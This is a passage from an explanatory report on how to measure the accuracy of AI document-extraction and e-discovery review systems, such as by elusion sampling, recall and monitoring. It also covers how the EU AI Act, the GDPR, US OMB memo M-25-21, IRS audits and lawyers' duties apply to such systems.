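In a small literature review for *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a model discarded 2,067 research records. People checked 207 of them and found one that it should have kept. The paper reports 99.1% recall for the checked records, which implies that about 110 were relevant. But one miss in a 10% sample suggests about ten misses among all the discarded records, which would lower recall to about 92%. The paper's 95% interval for the elusion rate (the share of discarded records that were relevant) goes up to 2.66%, or 55 records, which would lower recall to about 67%.

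Even a good sample of the discarded set misses errors that people make. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which software ranks five million documents and people review the most promising million:

| | Accepted by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Checked again | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
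| Relevant on the second check | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in total | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the team samples only the documents nobody reviewed, it estimates recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. If it uses all three samples, it estimates 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. A real review would also have to be very poor to reject so many relevant documents. But Redgrave's study had a gap almost as large. The sample of documents discarded by the older software contained no relevant ones, which gave a recall of 100%, while the expert's sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

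Even the 64% recall is uncertain, because it is based on only the 73 relevant documents among the 1,000 the expert read. Its 95% interval runs from 52% to 75%.

### How courts apply this to language models

In April 2025, a judge in a US lawsuit over insulin prices ordered one party to sample its full collection, not only the discarded part, according to ACEDS. That party was using older predictive software. Two 2026 cases involving newer AI tools differ on how much the other side may learn about the results.

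In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, aiR made the final decision on which documents were relevant, and people checked samples from each category. In June 2026, the court refused the plaintiffs' request for the elusion estimates because they had not identified a specific fault in what LinkedIn had handed over (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). A party can therefore run the right test without showing the other side the result.

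A week later, the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright case, agreed to much more openness. According to Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a party that uses AI to select documents must sample the discarded ones with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. By the usual formula, that takes about 2,400 documents, compared with 385 for the more common margin of 5 points. The party must also report recall, precision and elusion. If elusion exceeds 3%, the two sides must meet and the party must take corrective measures.

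The 3% limit, which Twigger considers demanding, is easy to meet when few documents in the collection are relevant. If only 2% are relevant, a system that discarded every document would have an elusion rate of 2%, within the limit. Its recall would be zero, so the requirement to report recall protects the other side better than the 3% limit does.

Recall counts every document equally, so a team that finds 90% of the relevant documents may still miss the one that decides the case. Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, attended a mock hearing in which the judge accepted AI review because of its recall and precision, and wrote that relying on these figures "is precisely the problem". An office that fills a database can partly address this by ranking fields by the harm an error would cause and testing the important ones more heavily.

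In extraction, the discarded set is the blank fields and any pages that never reached the model. Suppose 4,000 of the benefits office's records have null for the number of children. A reviewer checks the scans for 300 of these records and finds that six of the scans do give a number. That is 2%, so about 80 households probably have children that the system left out, and a test of only the filled fields would have missed them all.

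### Correcting a total

A checked sample can also improve a statistic based on the system's output. Suppose the office has 50,000 records and wants to know how many households rent from a housing association. The system marks 8.0% of them. In a random sample of 2,000, the system marks 7.8%, but people who read the documents find that the true share is 8.5%. The system was therefore 0.7 points too low in the sample, and the office adds this difference to the figure for all records:

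$$8.0\% + (8.5\% - 7.8\%) = 8.7\%$$

The sample alone would give an estimate of 8.5%. That is probably a little low, because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of marked records than the whole collection. The formula corrects for this difference.

The corrected estimate can also be more precise than one from the checked records alone. If the system missed 24 households in the sample of 2,000 and wrongly marked ten, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points instead of 1.2. Without the system's output, the office would have to check about 9,200 records to get the same precision. A less accurate system would save less work, because its errors would vary more from one sample to the next.

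This corrects the total but not the individual records. At the error rates in the sample, about 600 households are missing from the list and about 250 are on it by mistake, and the office doesn't know which. If the office writes to everyone on the list about a rule change, the 600 missing households won't get the letter. The correction may also be wrong for a single district, because the system's error rates there could differ from its overall rates.

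### Gradual release

Even a well-designed test can miss problems that arise in daily use, so it makes sense to start small. A Texas court began with a single type of case, and Extract's team began with a few councils. The team narrowed a list of 31 to 14, seven urban and seven rural, according to MHCLG's *First research session booked*. In April 2026, MHCLG Digital was still doing final tests with a small number of councils and said quality was a prerequisite for any wider rollout.

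The benefits office could begin by running the system in the background while clerks enter the forms as before. This amounts to double entry, and the system's mistakes can't affect anyone's payment. The office could then use the system's values for the standard form, with a clerk reviewing every value, and later stop reviewing the fields the system rarely gets wrong. For each step, the office should write down what would make it return to the previous one.

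### Monitoring and retesting

Once the system is in use, the office needs a regular random sample that includes records nobody reviewed. If the samples are small, the office will be slow to detect changes. Suppose it checks 100 rents a month and investigates if it finds four or more errors. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% each month. But if the rate rises to 3%, the chance of noticing in the first month is only about 35%. If the office instead combines three months of checks and investigates if it finds seven or more errors, the chance rises to about 80%. Over those three months, an office that processes 10,000 rents a month would store about 600 extra errors.

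Automatic counts are faster because they cover every record. If the share of blank rents doubles within a week, someone may have redesigned the form. Boban also recommends tracking how often staff override the system, though reviewers who stop paying attention will override it less often. According to the framework, staff who only check a system's work can lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes or take over when it fails. Having clerks enter the monthly sample from scratch would keep them in practice.

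A model update can change a tool's error rate. Extract's developers were already trying out the newly released Gemini 3 and Segment Anything 3 in the week that the tool's first test version reached councils, according to MHCLG's *Benchmarking begins*. They expected a significant improvement, but any test result for the old version would soon have applied to a tool that nobody used. i.AI suggests evaluating a "frozen snapshot" of a tool while development continues separately. Boban recommends a new test whenever the data, the model or any other part of the pipeline changes. That includes prompts, and the Cerebras agreement requires a party to disclose every change to its prompts within three business days.

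The office can retest without labelling everything again by running the old and new versions on the same documents and checking only the fields where they differ. Suppose they give different values for 300 of 10,000 fields, and people find that the new version is right in 180 cases, the old one in 90, and neither in 30. The new version therefore makes 90 fewer errors overall, however many errors the two share. But it also gets 90 fields wrong that the old one got right, and if most of those are rents, the update may do more harm than good.

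An acceptance test should also use documents the developers haven't seen. If they adjust a prompt until the system passes on the same 300 forms, the score no longer shows how well the system does on other forms.

### Is testing worth it for a small collection?

A council with a few hundred planning documents could object that a proper test would take more time than the software saves. i.AI's estimates for Extract give a rough idea of the time saved, though i.AI has low confidence in them. It expects 600 documents to take 515 hours by hand and 260 with Extract, or about 52 and 26 minutes per document.

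Having two people label 100 documents by hand takes about 172 hours and produces 100 finished records. Processing the other 500 with Extract takes about 217 hours, so the total is 389 hours and the council still saves 126 hours. With fewer than about 300 documents, however, the test would use up the whole saving, even before counting the time to settle disagreements, so the objection is right for many small collections.

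Councils can share the work of testing because they all use the same tool. Labelling i.AI's 413 test documents twice would take about 710 hours, or roughly two hours for each of the 348 planning authorities in England. i.AI reduced its own labelling work by using existing records, though these had gaps. Each council could then check a few of its own documents to see whether its maps are unusual. Thirty good drafts in a row would show only that the rate of poor ones is probably below 10%, but that is enough to reveal a serious mismatch, and officers review every draft anyway.

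Simple forms take much less time to test than maps. If labeling a form takes two minutes, two people can each label the same 300 forms in a combined 20 working hours. In the earlier example, a housing association's letters made 200 of 10,000 rents €60 too high, which cost the office €12,000 a month. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly have contained at least one of those rents.

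## What do laws and auditors require?

The EU's AI Act, data protection law, US budget office rules and lawyers' professional duties all cover some uses of extraction software, so an office can't always choose its own safeguards. These rules differ in when they apply and in whether they require anyone to measure errors.

### The EU's high-risk list and its exemption

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including determining admission to a university, evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, and helping a judge research and interpret facts. Housing benefits count as essential, so software that assessed Tavares's claim would be covered by the annex.

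Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system can exempt it if it meets one of four conditions, because such a system typically doesn't materially influence a decision. Extraction fits two of the conditions: performing a "narrow procedural task" and preparing for a later assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives as an example of such a task an AI system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which is almost a definition of extraction. Another condition covers systems that improve work a person has already finished, which could apply to a model that checks values a clerk has typed.

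A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Using a form to predict whether the applicant will commit fraud is profiling, but only copying their date of birth from it isn't.

The table shows how the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these rules. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and its guidelines don't bind courts.

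| What the system does | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts data from transcripts and CVs before the admissions process | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Evaluates transcripts to determine who is eligible for admission | High-risk | Influences the decision |
| Answers a benefits officer's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | The officer must review the information |
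| Flags benefit claims with possible inaccuracies for investigation | High-risk | Affects who faces delay or refusal |
| Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can complete them | Could be exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Extracts facts from claims filed with a court | Could be exempt | Preparatory task |
| Extracts the facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the ruling | High-risk | The parts count as one system |
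| Helps a lawyer to submit documents to a court | Not on the list | The lawyer doesn't act for the court |

The high-risk category depends on the system's purpose, so an office can't avoid it just by adding a human reviewer. Review still matters in some of the exempt examples, such as the one about factual questions, because it keeps the model's output from determining the decision.

Adding a safeguard can make a system lose its exemption. Portugal's ReClaim compares invoices with what applicants typed and marks the items that need a manual check. If the grants count as essential benefits, ReClaim resembles the Commission's example of a high-risk system that flags inaccuracies. The same model without the comparison might be exempt, but reviewers would then have to find the discrepancies themselves.

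### Is reading a university transcript high-risk?

Schubert and Bießmann describe their task, extracting courses from applicants' transcripts, as high-risk. Admission to a master's programme is clearly on the EU list, but it is less clear whether the extraction step falls under the exemption.

The European Commission considers a system that extracts relevant information from transcripts and converts it into a structured format to be exempt, as long as the system makes no decision on admission. It also considers software for "extracting, transforming, and organising" the data in application files exempt, because this is a preparatory task. On this reading, Schubert and Bießmann tested an exempt step within a high-risk process.

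The systems had to extract only the courses in computer science or mathematics and label each with one of the two subjects. Suppose a programme requires 60 credits in these subjects and an applicant has 64. If the model classifies an eight-credit course called "Quantitative Methods" as economics and leaves it out, the record shows 56 credits and the applicant seems ineligible. A staff member who works from the record won't know that the course exists.

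The Commission doesn't accept a task as narrow and procedural if the system makes a value judgement about data that matters to the decision, such as sorting it into "useful" and "less useful". Choosing which courses count comes close to that. The model can also leave a course out of the record, whereas an application sorted into the wrong folder is still complete. This difference weakens the argument a provider could make from recital 53, which also allows systems to sort documents into categories.

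If one AI system extracts applicants' credits and a second ranks applicants by them, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system. It makes an exception for parts that are genuinely separable, which the law firm Freshfields calls a "limited carve-out". These parts must not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". Taken literally, that condition could exclude most extraction from the exception, since the purpose of extraction is to structure data that someone will use to examine a case. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's transcript example.

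The exemption seems justified for a system that copies every course with its grade and credits and leaves staff to choose the relevant ones. In the Berlin study's task, the model makes that choice, so the case for classing the system as high-risk is at least as strong as the case for exempting it. A university could avoid much of this doubt by having the model copy all the courses and letting staff mark the relevant ones, which would also let staff see the courses they were rejecting.

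Accuracy plays almost no part in this classification. According to the Commission, a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it is risky. A system with an F1 of 0.5 could therefore be exempt as a narrow procedural tool. It would be harder to justify exempting it as a preparatory tool, because recital 53 requires the possible impact of a preparatory tool's output on the later assessment to be very low.

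### Which EU duties apply in December 2026?

The high-risk duties don't apply to any of these systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in education.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Providers that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one by that month, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work. A provider preparing early therefore has no finished standard for measuring accuracy.

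Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies that use them will have to monitor how they work and assign competent staff to oversee them. A provider that claims the exemption has much less to do. Under the European Commission's draft, it records the system's purpose, the condition it relies on and why the system doesn't profile anyone, then registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

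### What can someone do about a wrong record?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Its accuracy principle requires an office to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends on its purpose. The office must also be able to show that it complies.

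Suppose the benefits office stores Tavares's rent as €724.50 instead of €742.50. He can use his rights in this order:

1. He asks for a copy of the data the office holds about him and finds the wrong figure.
2. He asks the office to correct it and encloses his lease. The office normally has one month to respond, or up to three if the case is complex.
3. While the office checks, he can require it to restrict its use of the disputed figure.
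4. After correcting the figure, the office must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the old one, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

If the office refuses, he can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Correcting the record doesn't by itself change a benefit decision, so to get back payments he may have to appeal under national benefits law, which usually sets a deadline.

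The first step is the weak point because Tavares has no reason to suspect an error. The office could address this cheaply by printing the extracted values in its decision letter: "Monthly rent: €724.50. Children: 0." Tavares, the one person certain to know the correct values, could then check them. Some errors would still get through, because some people won't read the letter closely and others will keep quiet about a mistake in their favour.

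Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Extraction by itself is rarely such a decision, but the whole process is one if software reads the rent, calculates the benefit and sends the letter without anyone looking at the claim. European data protection authorities don't accept a token check as human involvement, so having a clerk approve every record unread wouldn't change that.

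A decision is harder to classify when a clerk makes it but always relies on the extracted figure. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Someone could apply this reasoning to extracted data. The argument seems weak for a rent copied from a lease, which, unlike a credit score, doesn't predict a person's behaviour. It would be stronger for a system that labels a claim as suspicious.

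### The "high-impact" category in the United States

US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on access to housing, credit and government services. For such uses, agencies have to follow seven minimum practices:

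- test the system before release, in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- complete an impact assessment, which covers the quality and suitability of the data
- monitor performance and possible harm after release
- train the people who operate the system
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer affected people a way to appeal
- take account of feedback from users and the public

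Agencies had a year to document that they follow these practices. They have to stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply unless they grant it a waiver.

Whether extraction is high-impact depends mainly on how staff use the extracted values. The blood pressure summaries at the Department of Veterans Affairs probably meet the definition, because staff decided disability claims from them. A system that only helps a caseworker find the right page probably doesn't, if the caseworker then reads the page. The memorandum has no express exemption for structuring data, so the EU and the US could classify the same tool differently. It also covers only federal agencies, which excludes Pennsylvania's document checks and Santa Clara's search for covenants.

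Each agency classifies its own AI uses. According to FedScoop, the Treasury labelled only one of at least 16 IT-related AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as high-impact. The public list has 61 IRS uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research and development, so outsiders can't check how the IRS classified about half of its uses.

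### The 2026 audit of the tax agency

On 28 September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published a report on how the IRS manages the risks of high-impact AI. When auditors asked whether the agency checks that the data for these models is good enough, managers said they had done the checks. But only one of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

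IRS officials accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made improving the records a priority. The agency agreed to standardise its checks and said it had already acted on the recommendation. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026, about seven months after the memorandum's deadline for documenting the minimum practices.

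The finding rests on only five cases, and missing documents don't prove that nobody ran the tests or that the systems are inaccurate. The auditors looked at the data that goes into the models, not at errors in the output, and the five cases may not include any system that reads forms. Even so, if nobody recorded how a system did in its first test, the agency can't tell whether a model update has made it worse.

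Other audits have dealt with accuracy more directly. In June 2026, the same inspector general told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated chat tools for tax collection (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). The inspectors at Veterans Affairs went further by opening 60 claims and counting the faulty summaries themselves.

### Lawyers' duty to check

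In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association said that lawyers' duty of competence requires them to verify a generative AI tool's output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. One of the opinion's examples is close to extraction. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

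This amounts to an acceptance test, but the opinion gives no sample size. A lawyer who reads 20 randomly chosen contracts and finds no mistakes can conclude only that probably fewer than about 14% of the rest have one. That may be enough for a first overview of a company's contracts, but not for a promise to a buyer that none of them has a certain clause. The opinion is also only advice, because each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers.

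Court rules also make lawyers personally responsible. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that, as far as they can tell after a reasonable inquiry, its factual claims have evidentiary support. Rule 26(g) imposes a similar duty when lawyers hand over documents to the other side. A lawyer whose filing includes a wrong contract value extracted by a model can't simply blame the software.

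The best-known court rulings on AI errors concern invented case citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting such citations. A lawyer can look up a citation or compare an extracted sum with the contract in a few minutes, but verifying that none of 500 contracts contains a certain clause takes far longer. For a large collection, testing a sample is often the only practical way to meet the duty to check the output.

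### Do the rules require a measured error rate?

| Rule | Does anyone have to measure accuracy? | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the instructions must state the accuracy | "Appropriate" |
| AI Act, exempt systems (from December 2027) | No | None |
| GDPR | Not expressly, but an office must be able to show that it took reasonable steps | No set rate |
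| M-25-21, high-impact uses | Yes, through tests before release and monitoring afterwards | None |
| American Bar Association opinion | Not always, but a test on a sample can replace reading everything | None |
| Agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems* | Yes, the parties must report recall, precision and elusion | Corrective measures if elusion exceeds 3% |

The only fixed number comes from an agreement between the two sides in one lawsuit. The laws and the memorandum leave it to the provider or the office to set the acceptable error rate.

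In the EU, the gap in legal requirements is widest for plain extraction. The AI Act will require accuracy figures for a system that evaluates applicants, but not for an exempt system that extracts data for a human evaluator, even though a wrong credit total can lead to the same rejection. The GDPR fills part of this gap, but an office can meet its duty to correct records by handling complaints one at a time, without finding out how many other records are wrong.

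A legal maximum error rate would be hard to set because some fields need a much stricter limit than others, and blank boxes can make the overall rate look low. These are good reasons not to set a legal limit, but they don't justify letting offices skip measuring their errors.

A more workable rule would require offices to publish the error rate for each important field, with the number of documents checked, the date and the model version. The tax agency's case shows why a duty to follow a process isn't enough. With a published rate, an inspector could check a fresh sample of documents to see whether it still holds.
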